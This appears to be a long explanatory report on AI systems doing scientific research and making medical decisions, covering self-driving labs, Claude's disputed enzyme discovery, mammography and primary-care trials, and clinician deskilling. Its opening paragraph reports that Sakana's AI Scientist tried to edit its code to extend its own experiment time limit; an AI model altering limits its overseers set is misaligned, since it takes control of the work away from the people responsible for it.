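The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, carries out almost all of a research project. Lu and colleagues (2024) tested it in machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory. It proposed ideas, wrote and ran the code, and drafted and reviewed papers, at a cost of about $15 per paper. When some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. People therefore controlled when an experiment stopped only as long as the system could not change the limit. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) groups it with Co-Scientist and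 Robin as systems that human experts still oversee.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

A self-driving laboratory combines robots with a program that selects experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which the program uses its current model to pick an experiment, turns it into instructions for the machines, analyses the data, and updates the model before picking again. A robot that repeats a fixed protocol is not autonomous in this sense, and *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) requires feedback from the experiment to influence the system's later decisions.

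A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, used such a cycle to make inorganic materials, with robots that could run experiments around the clock. Szymanski and colleagues reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They blamed the automated analysis of X-ray measurements, which could not reliably identify what the robots had made, and thought that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds.

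In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger project, in which the language model GPT-5 directed a robotic laboratory. Over six rounds GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins without living cells, and the project cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. People still prepared the chemicals and looked after the machines. The task suited AI because the laboratory could measure yield and cost after every round, giving GPT-5 quick feedback on its choices.

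*LabEvolver* (2026) presents an agent that takes a general goal from a person and works out the laboratory steps itself. A three-layer safety gate constrains the agent's actions, and after each experiment another part of the system writes new safety rules and strategies for future runs. The gate may prevent a spill, but someone still has to judge whether the experiment is worth doing. Language models also don't solve the older engineering problems. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that autonomy in a laboratory depends on far more than the model.

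AI has become better at reading data since A-Lab. In a test described in its August report, Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from a contract laboratory's tests of a chemical compound. Claude measured the purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%, and took 19 minutes. In a separate test on the same compound, Claude first reported that four signals had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had. A chemist who read only the first answer would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the molecule's structure. Anthropic notes elsewhere that in biology, taking coordinates from the wrong version of a genome can invalidate everything that follows.

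### Questions, money and publication

People keep more control over the start and end of research. Anthropic's managers, for example, decided to look for drugs against neglected diseases, which conventional drug companies would not pursue. R&D World reported that the managers did not say what would happen to any promising drug candidates.

Some funders use AI to screen applications. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés et al., 2024) describes a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain. Software picked out the proposals that looked least promising, and human experts checked its choices before the foundation rejected any proposals. This is level 2, with the usual risk that busy experts will agree with the software without checking carefully.

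AI can now write publishable papers, though people still choose which to submit. In 2025 Sakana sent three papers written by a later version of its AI Scientist to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. One scored high enough to be accepted, but Sakana withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand. Journals and conferences have their own rules on AI authors and reviewers.

### The enzyme system that Claude found

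The most disputed case of 2026 concerned a pattern in the DNA of viruses. On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compared the system to CRISPR, which researchers first noticed as an odd repeating sequence in bacteria and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

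Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Agents running the Claude Mythos 5 model carried out the search, as Constantin reported in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026). One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, and nobody intervened.

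The agents collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for human readers. One agent made the discovery during a detour, when it was reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats, checked whether any known system looked similar and searched for earlier papers on the subject.

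The system, which Anthropic named ART, consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a series of repeats about 200 DNA letters long. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists found that the virus copies the repeats into separate short RNAs. In existing data from one virus, these made up to 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably have a function, but nobody knows what it is. The scientists had not shown that the reverse transcriptase was active, let alone that it could edit genes.

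Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team already knew about the system. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large viruses, and the team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), he said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published its findings. The team had used Claude to write code and draft papers, and had shared unpublished work with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

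Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, which he acknowledged he could not prove. He told CNN that the two groups had "essentially the same finding", as Recul reported in *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He thought it more likely that earlier knowledge and human direction had played a larger part in the search than Anthropic's account suggested.

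Anthropic's technical paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), offers some evidence that Claude noticed the repeats for itself. It reports that the agent examined the DNA directly and that signals inside the model respond to repeated DNA. This evidence helps explain how Claude recognised the pattern, but it can't rule out that something Claude had already learned made this enzyme look worth examining. Outsiders can't compare the two findings until the Copenhagen team publishes its work.

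### Who made the decisive choices?

Anthropic's scientists chose to study reverse transcriptases, a family of enzymes that has long been useful in biotechnology. That choice greatly improved the odds of finding something interesting. They also selected the database and took over again after the search. The technical paper states that "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code", and people did all the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists.

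Claude made the choice that led to this system when it read the DNA beside one enzyme and judged the repeats worth reporting. Nobody had told it to look for repeats. A doctoral student who did the same would deserve much of the credit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely", which is fair as a description of the search but overstates Claude's part in the project as a whole.

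*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises a widely shared post arguing that an odd cluster of genes is often easy to find and that the real discovery is working out what it does. By that standard, Anthropic has not yet discovered ART, and as far as anyone can tell, neither has the Copenhagen team. The standard is a little harsh, because somebody has to notice a pattern before anyone can explain it.

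What happened to the rejected candidates matters more for Balestrero's warning than who gets credit. Claude reduced thousands of protein families to 19 reports, which the scientists could easily check. They had no practical way to judge everything the agents had passed over, so Claude's rejections were effectively final. The search was formally at level 3, since someone could have stopped it, but for the rejected candidates it was much closer to level 4. A missed enzyme harms nobody directly, but the same arrangement would be more worrying if agents were sifting reports of side effects.

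### Why mathematics is different

In mathematics, people can let AI search for an answer and still check the result. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, regardless of who or what wrote it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that agents were solving several problems a month from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI has since settled questions that are far more famous. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that is usually much easier than finding the proof.

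Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. The protein project needed two companies to make and test 1,320 molecules, and the tests showed only that some of them bound to a target. To find out whether a molecule cures a disease, researchers have to give it to people and wait, and even a good trial leaves some uncertainty. Medical research therefore depends much more than mathematics does on judgement about which results to trust.

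Checking a proof does not guarantee that anyone understands it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared on 11 September 2026 that AI companies were harming the subject by using famous problems as a benchmark. The signatories, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

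Mathematicians have long valued hard problems partly for the ideas people develop while trying to solve them. If a machine solves one first, fewer people may try. But mathematicians can still study the machine's proof and learn from it, as students learn from other people's proofs. Whether they do will depend on how readable the proofs are and whether universities still reward the effort.

The medallists' argument is weaker in medicine. A patient with leukaemia needs a drug that works, even if nobody can explain why yet. But a doctor who knows why a drug works has a better chance of predicting which patients it will harm.

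### Narrower topics and less checking

AI may also affect which questions scientists ask, even when they make every decision themselves. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

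One plausible reason is that AI works best with plentiful data, so researchers move towards subjects that already have it. This makes sense for each scientist but may leave fewer people working on difficult or neglected subjects. However, the study is observational, and ambitious scientists in busy fields may have adopted AI sooner. Much of the research also used older kinds of machine learning, well before agents could run a project. The loss of breadth is small but could grow if thousands of laboratories ask the same few models what to study next.

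In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do. These scientists may also think they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI can test. They could then produce more research but understand less. Messeri and Crockett drew on research into how people rely on outside sources of knowledge, and did not measure whether scientists who use AI actually understand less. A-Lab is at least consistent with their argument, since its automated results looked like a series of discoveries until outside chemists examined the data.

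Using more agents does not guarantee more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also affects people in groups. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

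Anthropic's enzyme search used a second agent to review each task, and Co-Scientist relies on agents that criticise one another. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test scientific research, and a reviewer with a specific job may do better than a group in which everyone comments. Their results are still a good reason to measure how many mistakes reviewing agents catch before counting those agents as a safeguard.

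### Discoveries that might have come later, or never

The strongest argument for delegation is that people cannot do some of this work. Yoon and colleagues explain that conventional software searches genetic databases for features somebody has specified in advance. An expert can notice other oddities but cannot read billions of sequences. Agents that can notice such oddities at the speed of software should find things that nobody would otherwise have seen.

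ART is a poor example because the Copenhagen team had apparently seen it already. Claude may have brought its publication forward by months. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems".

Robin's result is more persuasive. Doctors already prescribed ripasudil for another eye disease, but according to Robin's developers, nobody had proposed it for dry macular degeneration. The connection might have gone unnoticed for years. The protein project also produced molecules that bind to TNFα, a target on which several expert groups had failed. Like the leukaemia candidates, these results come from laboratory tests, so it is not yet known whether they will benefit patients.

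AI could also widen research by making it cheaper. A disease that affects mainly poor people attracts little investment when every candidate drug takes a specialist months to design. If an agent can do the early work in two days, a university or charity may be able to afford it. This would serve the Church's demand that AI's benefits reach those most in need. It would also partly offset the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, if people choose to spend the savings this way.

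Requiring a person to judge every candidate would remove most of these gains, because the agents are useful for examining more candidates than people can. A laboratory could instead have experts inspect a random sample of what the agents reject. In the enzyme search, reading 100 of the discarded families would have taken a few days and given a rough idea of how much Claude had missed.

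## Do medical decisions get better or worse when AI makes them?

AI improves some medical decisions, mostly narrow ones such as which mammograms need a second reader. When it advises clinicians on all aspects of a patient's care, the evidence so far is clearer that it improves their notes than that it improves the patient's health. AI working alone now beats doctors on many written and simulated cases, but researchers have seldom let it treat real patients without a clinician.

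A medical decision can come from a clinician alone, AI alone, or a clinician with AI. Most trials compare only clinicians with and without AI, so they can show whether AI helps the clinician but not whether a clinician with AI does better than AI alone. The missing comparison matters for judging the Church's rule that a person must make the decision.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the full results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as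 Lund University explains.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of about 11 cancers across the whole trial. The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure. AI narrowly met that standard, as the results were compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. ecancer reported that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but that difference, though real in this sample, could easily be due to chance.

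Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. In an earlier analysis of the same trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

MASAI had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone. At least one radiologist looked at every image, so the results support dropping the second reader in low-risk cases but not dropping both. Interval cancers are also only a stand-in for deaths, which take many more years to count. The program alone decided whether a second radiologist should look, though, so that step was still delegated to AI.

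### Advice for clinicians in Kenya and Nigeria

Most patients at Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit and return a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but may ignore the advice.

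*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly assigned officers to work with or without the AI tool. Doctors who did not know which group an officer belonged to rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. But when Penda telephoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

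The raters saw only the notes, which is a serious weakness because the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes. An officer who recorded more would look more competent even if the treatment stayed the same. OpenAI also paid for the study and helped analyse it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, stricter trial of the same tool. The trial followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics, and after the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all. Such low failure rates make a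 modest benefit hard to detect.

The AI group's notes were clearly better again. Korom and colleagues' error counts therefore probably reflected better records as well as better care.

The tool may still help a few patients a great deal. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician named Njeri says it prompted her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Such cases could be too rare to change an average, but at four cents a patient, the tool would be worth having even if it caught only a few.

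*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after reading comments from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient independently, which provided a check on the health worker's notes. Later the doctor compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which.

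The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With AI, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infection. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

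One explanation is that the model had only what the health worker had written down. Its advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctor had noted, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. The study is limited because the health workers were not responsible for the treatment, so they may have taken less care, and because they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor. Even so, it is a good reason to distrust any claim about medical AI that depends on someone grading written records.

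### Patients who ask a chatbot

Many people now consult AI with no clinician involved. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested 1,298 UK adults on ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

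When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was better than these users at naming conditions and about as good at choosing what to do.

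The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the first message left out important symptoms. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66 to 73% of all conversations, but only a third of the conditions the chatbots suggested were right, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking those out. Wording also mattered, as when two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar terms and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

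The participants were not ill, and people in real pain may describe their symptoms more fully. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, were far behind those of late 2026, and a newer chatbot may be better at asking for the missing symptoms. But the models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did when using them, so higher exam scores are weak evidence that newer models have fixed this problem.

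### AI without a clinician

Most evidence on AI working alone comes from written cases or simulators, where it now usually outperforms doctors. Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues reported in *Science* in April 2026 that a language model had outperformed doctors in all their experiments, according to an abstract reprinted by Medical Brief. One experiment compared second opinions from the model and from doctors on randomly selected patients in the emergency room of a large teaching hospital. This is stronger evidence than results from textbook cases, although a better second opinion helps a patient only if someone acts on it.

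In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) had a model manage simulated emergency cases from start to finish, interpreting text, sound and images in real time. The model stabilised its virtual patients and solved complex cases. The study compared it with more than 14,000 attempts by medical students and with one expert emergency doctor. However, students are a weak benchmark, and there were only four scenarios.

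*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a test of Google's conversational system AMIE with real patients at an academic medical centre. AMIE took their histories before urgent care appointments and listed possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician. Assessors who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as those of the primary care clinicians. The study had no comparison group of patients who went without AMIE, and it tested only AI's advice, since clinicians still made the decisions.

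In the closest thing to a trial of AI deciding alone, researchers in 2023 randomly assigned patients with type 2 diabetes either to a voice-based AI that adjusted their insulin doses or to standard care from a doctor. Patients with the AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those receiving standard care, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). An AI can adjust a dose every day, whereas a patient may wait weeks for an appointment. Reaching the right dose sooner is useful, but it does not show that these patients had fewer complications years later.

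In August 2026 Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argued from evidence like this that AI alone would soon provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, for much of the thinking in medicine. They expect it to be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of work by 2030. Two of the four authors have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

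Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They concede that most of the supporting studies used simulated patients, and that doctors still match or beat AI in a few studies, including some on cases with unusual features. In one comparison, a Microsoft system diagnosed difficult cases correctly about four times as often as doctors did, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

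In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that doctors "have to be in the loop". He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Patients' wishes matter, but they don't show which arrangement would save more lives. Ranji gave a more useful reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, citing medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement as a reason for caution. The Kenyan trials illustrate the danger, because a tool that clearly improved what clinicians wrote had no proven effect on how patients fared.

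### When the doctor makes the AI worse

By 2024, researchers had good reason to doubt that a doctor and an AI together would beat either one alone. Goh and colleagues found that doctors with GPT-4 diagnosed written cases only marginally better than doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone beat both groups. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result for chest X-rays. Also in 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. The combination beat both the people and the AI when the people were the better of the two, but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

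A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached a similar conclusion, according to Medical Economics. The later trials in Kenya and Nigeria add evidence from working clinics about how the partnership fails.

People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Efforts to reduce one can easily increase the other. For example, a hospital that keeps warning its staff about AI errors may teach them to ignore good advice.

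The clinical officers in Nairobi leaned towards rejecting the AI's advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts judged 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified. They may have been too harsh, since an officer might have known something that the notes left out. But Penda had noticed the same pattern in the earlier study, when officers ignored many sound alerts for the first month. Coaching the officers and showing them how they ranked against their colleagues got more of them to act on the alerts.

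In Nigeria, health workers followed some unhelpful AI recommendations and ignored some helpful ones. Abaluck and colleagues counted 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move a plan's tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's choices as towards them. The health workers followed a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones, so their review was a weak check on the AI.

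An invented example shows how these mistakes add up. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. The doctor accepts 72 of the right answers and replaces the other 18 with wrong ones. The doctor also corrects 3 of the AI's 10 wrong answers. Together they get 72 + 3 = 75 cases right, 15 fewer than the AI alone. If the doctor would have got 70 right working alone, a trial comparing doctors with and without AI would still show an improvement with AI.

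As in the earlier example of the surgeon, a doctor working with an AI gets more cases right than the AI alone only if the doctor corrects more errors than they introduce. Let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *r* the share of its right answers that the doctor rejects, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the doctor corrects. The share of cases the pair gets right is *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. In the example, *p* is 0.9, *r* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.3. The table varies these values.

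| Per 100 cases | AI alone | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers corrected | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90 | 18 | 3 | 75 |
| Doctor catches every AI error | 90 | 18 | 10 | 82 |
| Doctor overrules the AI rarely and with good reason | 90 | 2 | 5 | 93 |
| Same *r* and *c* as in the example, weaker AI | 50 | 10 | 15 | 55 |

With an AI this accurate, a doctor who rejects a fifth of its right answers will lower the score even if they catch every mistake, because there are only 10. The same doctor raises the weaker AI's score. The doctor's corrections and wrong rejections cancel out when the AI is right 60% of the time, and above that the doctor does more harm than good. As AI improves, the same way of working can therefore go from protecting patients to harming them.

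Counting cases treats all errors as equal, but some do more harm than others. If the three corrections prevented deaths and the 18 needless rejections each led to an extra scan, most people would prefer to have the doctor check the AI. The doctor could also review fewer cases. Suppose the doctor decides only the 20 cases with the lowest AI confidence ratings and gets 14 right, while the AI gets 79 of the other 80 right. The total is then 93. MASAI similarly used the second radiologist's time for the riskiest images. This approach fails if the AI's high-confidence answers are often wrong, so the hospital would still have to spot-check the other 80.

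### Do doctors lose their skills?

A doctor can correct an AI only if they could have reached the right answer without it. Relying on AI might weaken that ability, an effect researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least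 one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers suggested that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and had become less focused without it. They cited an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, and a mammography study in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support.

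But this was an observational study, and the centres' workload rose at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The centres that started with the highest detection rates saw the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The doctors also knew whether the AI was on.

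The AI-assisted colonoscopies raise a further doubt, because doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the 28.4% from before AI arrived. If AI helps doctors find growths, that figure should be higher, unless the later patients had fewer growths to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and other factors, and the fall in the detection rate for unassisted colonoscopies remained. The later group also contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so differences between the patients can't easily explain all of the fall. There was no sign that doctors missed more of the dangerous growths, as the average number of advanced adenomas found per patient barely changed.

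In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may simply be shifting their attention. If AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing every part of the bowel and deciding what to remove. They called this skill reallocation and considered it harmful only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads. They recommended regular practice with the AI off and separate checks of how doctors perform with and without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses and asked for proper trials.

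A Norwegian trial has since tested for deskilling and found none. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards, which after adjustment was no different from their starting rate.

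Both results may be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after AI was no longer available, so any effect might fade once doctors have to look for themselves again. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and all the doctors had more experience by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

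Okumura and colleagues also found that unassisted detection held steady over three years, and *Endoscopy* titled its editorial on their work *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Deskilling in medicine is therefore a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it is thin. Nearly all of that evidence concerns one visual task and doctors who had trained without AI. The bigger risk may be to students who never learn to do the task alone.

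### Which tasks to keep, share or hand over

The evidence for letting AI make medical decisions is strongest when the task is narrow, the target is measurable and mistakes show up quickly. Adjusting insulin for type 2 diabetes meets all three conditions. Deciding which mammograms need only one reader meets the first two, and although mistakes take longer to appear, a very large Swedish trial made up for that. In both cases, people still chose the target and could see how often the system missed it. Having AI read low-risk mammograms without a radiologist is a plausible next step, but researchers should test it in a trial before a screening programme tries it.

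It makes sense for doctors and AI to share decisions when each can catch what the other misses. AI helps inexperienced doctors find growths during a colonoscopy, so hospitals could give it to trainees first and schedule some sessions without it. Automatic checks of a clinician's notes are cheap and appear safe, and they may occasionally prevent a disaster. Clinics that buy such a tool should expect that getting staff to use it well will take more effort than installing it. They should also measure patient outcomes, because better notes proved a poor guide to them.

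Clinicians should still be the ones who find out what is wrong, by examining the patient, noticing what the patient has not mentioned, and deciding what to ask next. AI does worst when it relies on an incomplete account from someone else, whether a health worker in Kano or a member of the public typing into a chatbot. Surgery and other physical procedures also remain with people for now, as do choices that depend on a patient's values.

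Diagnosis from a complete set of records is the hardest case to judge. AI alone is probably already better at it than most doctors, and giving a doctor the final say may well make the result worse. But the evidence comes mainly from cases in which the diagnosis didn't affect any patients. Hospitals could find out by running trials of all three arrangements, with a doctor stepping in only when the AI is unsure or a patient is getting worse. Until they do, requiring a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis is a sensible precaution, though nobody has shown that it makes patients safer.

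In places with few doctors, the alternative to AI is often a health worker with three years' training, or nobody. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. A tool that performs a little worse than a good doctor could still greatly improve care there. The trials in Kenya and Nigeria tested AI only as an adviser to health workers, so they cannot show how patients would do if AI made the decisions.

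## Can an ethical decision about a patient be left to a machine?

Parts of the decision can be left to AI, which can forecast what each option would lead to and set out the arguments as clearly as many professionals. But people who accept the same forecast can still disagree about what to do, and somebody has to decide what counts as a good result. If nobody does so openly, the choice ends up in a program's settings, where patients rarely see it.

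### When everyone agrees on the facts

Suppose a man of 82 with advanced dementia has pneumonia. His doctors think a ventilator would give him a 40% chance of leaving hospital after weeks of sedation, probably to live in a nursing home. His son and daughter both accept that figure, but his son wants the doctors to try, while his daughter is sure her father would have hated it.

A laboratory test can show whether the doctors were right about the pneumonia, but the man's outcome can't show which of his children was right. If he dies on the ventilator, his son can still reasonably think it was worth trying.

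Better forecasts settle some disagreements that look ethical. If the man's chance were 2%, the son might well give up the idea. But forecasts don't settle the hardest cases, which *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes as those with no medically superior option, where the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits.

A program that decided whether to use a ventilator would have to weigh a few more months of life against weeks of sedation, and it might do so in a way that it learned from its training data and that no one had examined.

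### How values get into a program

Leo XIV's point that AI is not morally neutral is easiest to see when resources are scarce. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, a survey of medical staff, patients and students, describes two competing principles for allocating donor livers. One gives the next liver to the patient most likely to die without it, and the other favours patients who will live longest after the transplant. There is no agreed way to measure benefit, so even a hospital that prefers the second principle has to choose a definition of it.

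In some systems, such ethical choices are public. The score that ranks Americans waiting for a lung includes predicted survival for five years after the transplant, up from one year in an earlier version. According to UNOS (2024), the non-profit that has long run the US matching system, the score also accounts for biological disadvantages such as a rare blood type or unusual height, and for whether the candidate is a child or has donated an organ. Donating a kidney does not make someone need a lung more urgently, so the extra priority for past donors is a judgement about fairness, which anyone who disagrees can find and object to.

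### The UK's liver score

When a liver becomes available in the UK, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score usually determines which adult gets the first offer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) traces the score to a working group formed in November 2013, which had to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. The group recommended ranking patients by how much they would benefit, and the scheme began in March 2018. Before that, livers went to regional centres, which ranked patients by how ill they were.

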